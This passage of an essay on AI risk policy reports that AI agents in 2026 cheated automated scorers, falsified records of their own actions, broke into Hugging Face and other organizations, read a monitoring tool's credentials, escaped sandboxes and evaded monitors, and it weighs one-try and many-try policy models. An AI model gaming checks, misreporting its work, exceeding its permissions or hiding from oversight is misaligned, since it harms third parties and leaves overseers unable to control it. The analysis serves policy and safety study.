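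Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of drug approval would suit frontier AI. The FDA approves a particular molecule, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it isn't clear when the result should count as a new product. A drug that fails its trials poses little danger on the shelf, while someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Drug testers also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, but AI testers may not have imagined the worst ones, just as banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

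Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, accept that regulators can't analyze or audit deep learning systems the way they could earlier technologies. They would still adapt the expert-agency model that worked in aviation and nuclear power.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the comparison with the FDA more firmly. In July 2026, it complained that evaluations under a White House executive order had in practice created an FDA-style regime for AI without a clear standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed a model after a reported request from the White House. According to Cato, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

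The FDA did not start with clear standards either. Carpenter and Ezell note that its requirements developed alongside pharmacology and experimental design, and they expect AI regulators to need a similar period of trial and error. Drug regulators had decades for this, and even if a mistake killed many people, Congress could still change the law afterwards.

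## What the incidents of 2026 show about learning from failure

AI agents have a much shorter record of causing trouble outside the laboratory than aircraft, reactors or medicines do, and the main cases date from April to September 2026. These cases bear on four questions that divide the two views: whether people notice failures, whether they can contain them, whether they can correct them before the next model arrives, and whether small failures are a good guide to large ones.

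| Failure | Began | Who noticed, and when | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organizations | April | Anthropic, in a review after 21 July | 30 July |
| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) target real people and organizations | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | 4 August |
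| OpenAI's agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | OpenAI, in a later review | 25 September |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI's monitor, after 15 minutes | Late September |

### How the Hugging Face attack came about

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. OpenAI later traced most of the trouble to an internal research model that it had trained to be very persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, contributed less.

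No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat, and found each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

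The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended route, a check OpenAI had never built. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have cheated without breaking into anything.

They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

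### Whether people notice

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. Its agents posted their first message to one another on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the security test and advised that the run did not need to stop.

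On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the server that held the message board, and the next day OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. The attack began four days later, about six weeks after the internal team's observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot the signs and to act on them.

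Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about agents' activity inside its systems.

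In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organizations during tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs (Fortune, 2026). The earliest breach dated from April, at least 13 weeks before the public heard of it. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, Anthropic found the breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three organizations had not noticed them.

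Such rare events are easy to miss. If each breach happened in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three.

AISI was faster. Its staff noticed the activity three days after it began and opened an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute then declared an incident and ended the tests. It published its findings a week later.

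Supporters of the many-try view can point out that another company's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, much as a near miss at one airline should warn the rest. Supporters of the one-try view would answer that Anthropic found what it knew to look for, and that nobody knows how many other failures remain hidden. Auditors could help estimate that number by secretly planting realistic breaches in a company's records. If reviewers found 95 out of 100, they probably missed few real breaches. If they found only 30, Anthropic's three known breaches would suggest a true total of about ten.

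### Whether anyone can contain them

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already slowed because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of every main coordinator the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended, so at least some of the containment may have been luck.

Agents remained active inside OpenAI for another week. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the server. That day, agents also read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Less than three hours earlier, that tool had raised the alert that exposed the agents. A system that wanted to avoid being shut down would have had good reason to target the tool first.

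Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI disabled the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

The damage was smaller in the other cases. In a technical report quoted by Willison (2026), AISI said its agents' attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI's agents gathered only public information on the US government sites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The research group Transluce said that agents apparently from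 OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

On the many-try view, this record is encouraging because Hugging Face recovered within days of an attack by hundreds of agents working together. On the one-try view, the damage stayed small mainly because the agents were pursuing a test score and had no use for Hugging Face once their runs were over.

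Recovered incidents cannot show that an unrecoverable one is impossible. Even if 100 independent failures had all been recoverable, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the irrecoverable share would still be about 3 per cent. That limit applies only to systems like the ones that failed, not to much stronger ones. People can also compile a list of incidents only if no failure has left them unable to, so the list would look reassuring even if the irrecoverable share were fairly high.

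A better test of containment would use agents that try to escape and stay hidden. OpenAI ran an exercise of this kind in September, in which teams of agents tried to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That does not rule out difficult routes, which a more capable model might manage.

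In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, had also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products. METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

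### Whether correction keeps up

After OpenAI's first repair, the rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet again about 47 hours later. They also set up a new message board, because the repair had blocked the old methods but had not changed what the agents were inclined to do.

OpenAI did much more after the attack. It cut research systems off from most of the internet, added separate layers of isolation, and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI said in August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It estimated that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for.

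Anthropic also responded by temporarily halting training, tightening security and making organizational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

A similar failure began at AISI on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had described its own. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access with some safety filters off, and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. A specialist government body repeated much of the mistake within a week of a public warning, so such warnings clearly take time to change how people run tests.

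The September episode is a better measure of what OpenAI learned. The company had become much better at noticing and stopping a failure, though it had not prevented one. In July, agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. On 20 September, the alert came after 15 minutes. OpenAI took about twelve days to stop the tests in July and less than three hours to stop the run in September.

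OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after this episode and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, when OpenAI announced it in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Someone who expects many tries would see repeated pauses as part of the method, and each round so far has been shorter and less harmful than the one before. A skeptic would say that the models keep finding new ways to escape and that each patch works only until a better model arrives. Developers could test these views by running each new model in the same test environment and publishing how often it made a serious attempt to escape. The rate would fall if corrections carry over to more capable models and rise if the models improve faster than the corrections.

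The published figures aren't enough to answer this yet. AISI's and Anthropic's rates are not directly comparable. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its runs, but it included failed attempts and gave its agents access to the open internet. Anthropic counted only successful entries and found three breaches in 141,000 runs, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, but no rate can be calculated without the number of runs it reviewed.

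### What the agents tried to hide

OpenAI's agents recognized that they were being tested and discussed at length how the scorer would judge them. They still behaved badly while trying to look good to the scorer. Testers usually have the opposite worry, that a model will behave well when it recognizes a test.

At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, or around half by looser criteria. About 7 per cent falsified something, though every case the investigators found was a small trial. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and said so in their written reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read this reasoning.

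According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI also reported signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that were more serious than it had expected. Most of the behavior came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5.

When an agent reasons openly, a monitor that reads its reasoning can catch a plan before the agent carries it out, which helps the many-try side. But an agent that hides its actions from a scorer may also hide its reasoning once it expects someone to judge that too. OpenAI's training guidelines keep graders away from the reasoning for this reason, and its safeguards now rely heavily on models continuing to reason honestly.

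Investigators could test how much they depend on agents' written reasoning by having one team examine only the agents' actions while another also reads the reasoning. If both teams found nearly the same misconduct, monitoring could still work without readable reasoning. If the first team missed most of what the second found, a model that stopped writing down its plans would be much harder to catch.

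Even with the reasoning available, the investigators could not read it all themselves, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied.

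### Whether small failures predict large ones

The July attack had smaller forerunners. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply. On 26 May, agents used other people's accounts to post material on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the later breach.

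These early failures also helped cause the attack. Agents that bypassed a restriction in training sometimes earned a reward for completing the task, which made them more likely to bypass restrictions again. The agents that built the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use. A developer that lets a small failure continue during training may therefore be training the model to repeat it.

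The many-try argument depends most on the claim that weak systems' failures resemble those of stronger ones, and this is good evidence for it. Anyone who had understood the May messages could have guessed roughly what was coming. But OpenAI's staff saw several pieces of the evidence at the time and did not connect them. The comparison also covers only a few weeks, similar models and the same motive, so we can learn little from it about a system powerful enough to take over, or one with aims beyond its current task.

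The agents' behavior also depended heavily on their setting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise its systems during the security test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but if changing the setting can make that much difference, a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another.

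In a fair test, researchers would study the failures of today's model and, before the next one is trained, write down how they expect the new model to fail and how seriously. If they foresaw most of the serious failures over several generations of models, developers would have reason to trust small failures as a guide. If the worst failures kept surprising them, the one-try side's doubts would look justified.

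On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. How serious a warning it was depends partly on what the same agents would have done with more at stake. METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder, but that question was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. The question is now harder to answer because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, so neither the investigators nor the company's own researchers could run it again.

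## Dividing a budget when unsure which view is right

The incidents of 2026 don't settle how a much more powerful system would fail, so funders, laboratories and governments have to divide their money without knowing which view is right. The chance of permanent loss is *f* × *q*, where *f* is the chance of a serious failure and *q*, the irrecoverable share, is the chance that nobody can undo the failure once it happens. Pre-deployment assurance lowers *f*, and resilience lowers *q*.

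The two views disagree about how large *q* is and about whether effort can lower it. The second disagreement matters more for dividing a budget. Someone who thinks *q* is 0.9 but expects a year's work to halve it has a good reason to fund that work, while someone who thinks *q* is 0.1 and can't be reduced should spend the money on *f*.

### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use a similar product with three factors:

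*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Roughly, *f* corresponds to *c* and *q* corresponds to *g* × *e*, although *q* also covers a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

When the total risk is calculated by multiplying several factors, one proposed rule is to spend the money on the factor it could halve the most times. Halving any factor halves the total risk, but equal absolute cuts can have different effects. Reducing a factor from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the risk, while reducing one from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by only a ninth.

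A factor close to one is often very hard to reduce. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on containing the damage and would fund deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. The one-try side reasons about powerful AI in the same way. The paper's AI example, a system that kills people to stop them interfering with it, gives this reasoning some support, because such a system would be trying to reach everyone and could anticipate the survivors' plans.

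For most dangers, the paper recommends spending on all three defences because the cheapest improvements to each one run out. That advice assumes a large budget. A small budget may all be spent while the first defence is still the best use of the money.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A funder has ten units of effort to divide between assurance and resilience. The chance of a serious failure starts at 20 per cent, and each unit of assurance cuts it by 5 per cent of its current value. In a one-try world, *q* stays at 1 whatever anyone does. In a many-try world, *q* starts at 0.5, and each unit of resilience cuts it by 10 per cent of its current value.

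With five units on each, *f* falls to about 15.5 per cent. The chance of permanent loss is therefore 15.5 per cent in the one-try world. In the many-try world *q* falls to about 0.30, and the chance of permanent loss is 4.6 per cent. The funder weights these two results by how likely each world seems:

| Credence in the one-try world | Loss with 0 units on assurance | With 5 units | With 10 units | Best number of units |
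|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 6.6% | 0 |
| 30% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 8 |
| 40% | 10.1% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 10 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 10 |

The best allocation changes quickly as credence in the one-try view rises. Below about 16 per cent, the funder should put everything into resilience, and above a third, everything into assurance. Assurance is the better choice even when the one-try world is the less likely one, because more is at stake in that world. At 30 per cent credence with the budget split evenly, the one-try world contributes 4.6 of the 7.8 percentage points of risk.

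Choosing the wrong split matters less than these swings suggest. Between 10 and 40 per cent credence, the even split is at most about 0.6 percentage points worse than the best one. It does less well outside that range, and is 3.5 points worse for someone certain of the one-try view. A funder who can't name a credence might prefer eight units on assurance and two on resilience, which is at most 1.9 points worse than the best split at any credence.

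The reason to split the budget here is doubt about which view is right. Each unit cuts its target by a constant percentage, so a funder certain of either view would spend all ten units on one approach. Diminishing returns would be a second reason to split, and it is the one Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give. If each unit of resilience after the fifth cut *q* by only 3 per cent, even a funder certain of the many-try view would move the other five units to assurance.

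### What the example leaves out

The example ignores learning from failures. In the many-try world, an even split leaves about an 11 per cent chance of a failure that people recover from. If the lessons from such a failure halved the chance of failure in the next period, the average reduction, including cases where no such failure happens, would be about 5 per cent, as much as a whole unit of assurance provides.

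It also assumes that assurance works. If each unit cut *f* by only 1 per cent, a funder with 40 per cent credence in the one-try world should put everything into resilience. Believing that there is only one try therefore does not justify paying for theory or tests unless the funder also believes that this work will make failure less likely.

Timing is missing too. A proof that arrives after the dangerous system is in use doesn't affect *f*, and a vaccine factory that opens after the attack doesn't affect *q*. Work with a long lead time may have to start first, even if quicker work looks like better value today.

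Some measures reduce risk on one view but increase it on the other. Suppose releasing a model early cuts *q* by 10 per cent in the many-try world, because defenders get practice, but raises *f* by 5 per cent in both worlds. The risk then falls by 5.5 per cent in the many-try world and rises by 5 per cent in the one-try world. Starting from the even split, early release is worthwhile only for someone whose credence in the one-try world is below about 25 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation too, though they mention that travel restrictions in a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

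### What waiting is worth

The example has a fixed amount of effort and ignores the benefits of AI, so it can't show whether to delay a system to learn more about it. Economists have studied that kind of choice since Arrow and Fisher considered, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. They found that preserving the wilderness has extra value when people may learn more about its worth. This extra value is now often called option value, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

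Suppose a development has a 60 per cent chance of making $10 million, $1 million of it in the first year, and a 40 per cent chance of losing $10 million. Building now is worth $2 million on average. If a year's study would reveal which case is true, the developer can wait and build only in the good case. This gives up the first year's gain but avoids the loss, so waiting is worth $5.4 million on average.

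Waiting loses its advantage if the developer can undo the project. If knocking it down after a bad first year limited the loss to $1 million, building now would be worth $5.6 million, slightly more than waiting. Waiting also has no advantage if the study would reveal nothing, because the developer would lose a year and face the same gamble. Anyone defending a pause on these grounds has to argue both that a mistake would be hard to reverse and that people will know more when the pause ends.

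### When learning takes only time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that use it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

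Let *N* and *O* be a sector's output with the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, and *r* the rate at which society discounts the future. The chance that a disaster is coming is *μ*, its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming is *λ*, and the chance that the sector gets stuck is *η*. If the damage is *d* times the new technology's output, and both technologies suit the sector equally well, the sector should switch when

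*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly risk of getting stuck, multiplied by the total cost of being stuck from then on. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors can switch as time passes, starting with the least dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, arriving after 20 years on average. If it comes, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

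A better technology should spread more slowly if its damage is larger than its benefits, because the damage grows along with the technology. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent makes the discounted long-run damage about seven times as large for the same initial level. A short delay also gives up little compared with the benefits of a technology that keeps growing so fast. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth favors faster adoption.

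Companies in the model switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector according to the harm that companies ignore, or keeping the most dangerous sectors closed to it until it looks safer.

The argument relies on quiet years being evidence of safety. People on the one-try side could reject that premise, because years would also be quiet if a system were waiting for a good chance to take over.

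People who hold the many-try view can also object to the assumption that we learn about a technology's dangers just as fast whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and think it reasonable, since people can notice many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. But they accept that early use might teach people about the dangers, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, though this might also increase the risk.

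### When learning requires use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it, so nothing is learned without adoption.

Suppose use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and people count the second period's results at 90 per cent of their value. If they can withdraw the technology, adopting it fully in the first period is worth

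(1 − 3*μ*) + 0.9(1 − *μ*)

The first part is the expected result of using it now. The second is the benefit of continuing if it proves harmless. The total is positive whenever *μ* is below about 49 per cent. If people could learn nothing from using it, they should adopt it only if *μ* is below 33 per cent. Between 33 and about 49 per cent, they should accept an expected loss now to learn whether it is harmless.

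The next table shows how much of the technology people should adopt in the first period under different assumptions. The numbers are again invented. Those for learning by waiting are based on a 50% chance of detecting a harmful technology before the second period.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by waiting, can't undo | Learning by use, can undo | Learning by use, can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
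| 30% | All | None | All | 59% |
| 35% | None | None | All | 46% |
| 45% | None | None | All | None |

If people can't undo the adoption of a technology, the chance to learn by using it makes an optimist more cautious and can make a mild pessimist bolder. An optimist who sees a 30 per cent chance of harm holds back some adoption instead of adopting fully. A pessimist who sees a 35 per cent chance tries the technology on a large scale instead of not adopting it at all. At 45 per cent, the possible damage outweighs the value of anything people could learn.

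The chance to learn is a reason to adopt a technology faster when its harm shows up only in use and people can reverse their decision. If they can't reverse it, this is still a reason for someone who is only slightly pessimistic. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs but can miss harm that depends on how people change their behavior. For example, a test of a social media algorithm may find nothing wrong because the broader effects appear only once people use it.

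Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a single company deciding whether to use AI. If the company has enough to learn about its own needs, it should run a limited trial early and delay any commitment that is hard to reverse. But that company is protecting its own investment, and a trial that is safe for it may not be safe for everyone else.

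Gans also finds that preparing for harm can reduce the value of learning. If people can withdraw a technology, discovering early that it is harmful lets them prevent further damage. Better defences make that damage smaller, so people gain less from the early discovery. Spending on resilience can therefore weaken the case for releasing a technology quickly to learn about it, even though it makes each release less dangerous.

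His model assumes that people survive the first period and remain in control. He considers ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and leaves out the danger that AI will concentrate power. If the first bad outcome were permanent, nobody could use the lessons from it. A deceptive system might also reveal much less than the model assumes. In the model, if the chance of harm starts at 35 per cent, full adoption without any sign of trouble should settle whether the system is harmful. But if a harmful system would show signs of trouble only one time in ten, seeing none lowers the chance of harm only to about 33 per cent.

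### A limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about a technology both from using it and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a company can scale up a technology but never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success.

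The regulator works out the best path for expansion using only what it knows, then sets that path as an upper limit, which can change as new evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly, and the regulator should not force it to speed up. Because the company is more eager than society to expand, it holds back only when it sees a good enough reason, and society benefits from that caution too.

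Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and whichever preference of this kind it has. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later. They add that a slower pace leaves time to develop protections, a benefit not included in their basic model.

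Amodei proposed a fixed waiting period, which is a simpler version of an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule could lengthen the wait after an attack like the one on Hugging Face and shorten it once outside investigators had checked the repairs.

The model has one company and one regulator, so it leaves out races between companies or countries. The regulator also needs an initial estimate of the danger before it can calculate any limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. Someone on the many-try side could treat the attack as another useful lesson and adjust the limit slightly. Someone on the one-try side might set the limit at zero for any system that could take over, because no evidence from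 weaker systems would be enough to raise it.

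## Which measures hold up under both views

A funder or government can choose its first measures without deciding how many tries there will be, because people on both sides have reason to want some of the same ones. Other measures would help if one view is right and waste little except money if the other is. Some would do serious harm if the view behind them turned out to be wrong.

| Group | Measure | On the one-try view | On the many-try view |
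|---|---|---|---|
| Useful on both | Security of model weights | Keeps a dangerous model away from less careful people | Keeps rollback possible |
| Useful on both | Incident reporting | Warns officials about systems in internal use | Lets other developers learn from a failure |
| Useful on both | Independent evaluation | Takes the decision to continue out of the developer's hands | Finds faults the developer missed |
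| Useful on both | Practised ability to stop | Makes a halt possible | Makes rollback fast |
| Useful on one, nearly harmless on the other | Agent foundations | Might supply a theory to trust at the critical try | Costs some salaries |
| Useful on one, nearly harmless on the other | Resilience of sectors such as power and health | May only delay the first critical try | Limits the damage from most failures |
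| Useful on one, harmful on the other | Pivotal acts | Might stop other developers in time | Let one group override everyone else to prevent a recoverable failure |
| Useful on one, harmful on the other | Early open release for the sake of learning | Spreads weights that nobody can recall | Gives researchers and defenders practice |
| Useful on one, harmful on the other | Long pauses | Give researchers time | Cost years of benefits and of practice with stronger systems |

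Some of these placements are open to dispute. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, listed information security among four kinds of work that could each improve the odds. By February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was less sure that protecting model weights should be the first security priority. Keeping the weights from the most capable states is extremely hard, and he worried that Anthropic's efforts had drawn attention away from ordinary improvements that would help against many threats.

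The case for practising a shutdown became stronger in July, when OpenAI found a model from the family behind the Hugging Face attack still running nine days after it had disabled the test. A laboratory could rehearse by shutting down every copy of a model on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes.

Agent foundations is only "nearly" harmless because, as Soares warns, research that helps people direct AI can also help them make it more powerful. Whether a pause holds up under both views depends on its length. A short pause is easy to reverse, but patients can't recover the medical research lost during a ten-year one.

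None of the measures that help under both views would make a system safe if it were capable of taking over, so someone still has to decide when developers should stop.

### Tying safeguards to measured capability

The main attempt to satisfy both sides is to decide in advance when a developer should stop using or scaling up its models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

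Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft, or stop if it can't. Someone on the many-try side can accept this because the strictest controls apply only when tests point to a danger. Someone on the one-try side can accept it if the threshold is safely below the critical try and the developer really will stop when required.

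Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic defined its next levels of safeguards in detail but left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

Karnofsky believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate, and a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to. In May 2025, the company activated the set of safeguards it calls ASL-3.

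Setting thresholds proved harder. Reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

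### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no such general promise. The exceptions had already grown wider before that:

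| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked the required safeguards | If another developer was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
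| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and it didn't | In other cases, after explaining its reasoning |

Version 3.0 applies these conditions to "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so this threshold may be close, though the two measures use different baselines.

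Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also doubts that one company could meet the security standards it had expected to need later. The research organization RAND says a standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

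Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy was distorting the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some that only its staff use. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that matters to the conclusions. Williams and Freund complain that the company is still largely "grading its own homework". They disliked the change at first, then decided that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise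 Anthropic probably would not have honored. But they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

Other critics focus on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for making the promise. Yudkowsky says he never believed the promise.

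Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His reply justifies the policy's wording but not the employees' assurances. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it would reasonably have given those assurances more weight than an exception in a footnote.

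### What a promise is worth if it bends

Whether Anthropic should stop alone depends on how its rivals would respond. In the earlier scenario of five developers, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls from about 67 to about 59 per cent if one stops and nothing else changes, which is a large improvement when the catastrophe is permanent. But if losing that developer's research and example raises the risk from each of the other four to a little over 24 per cent, the overall risk returns to about 67 per cent.

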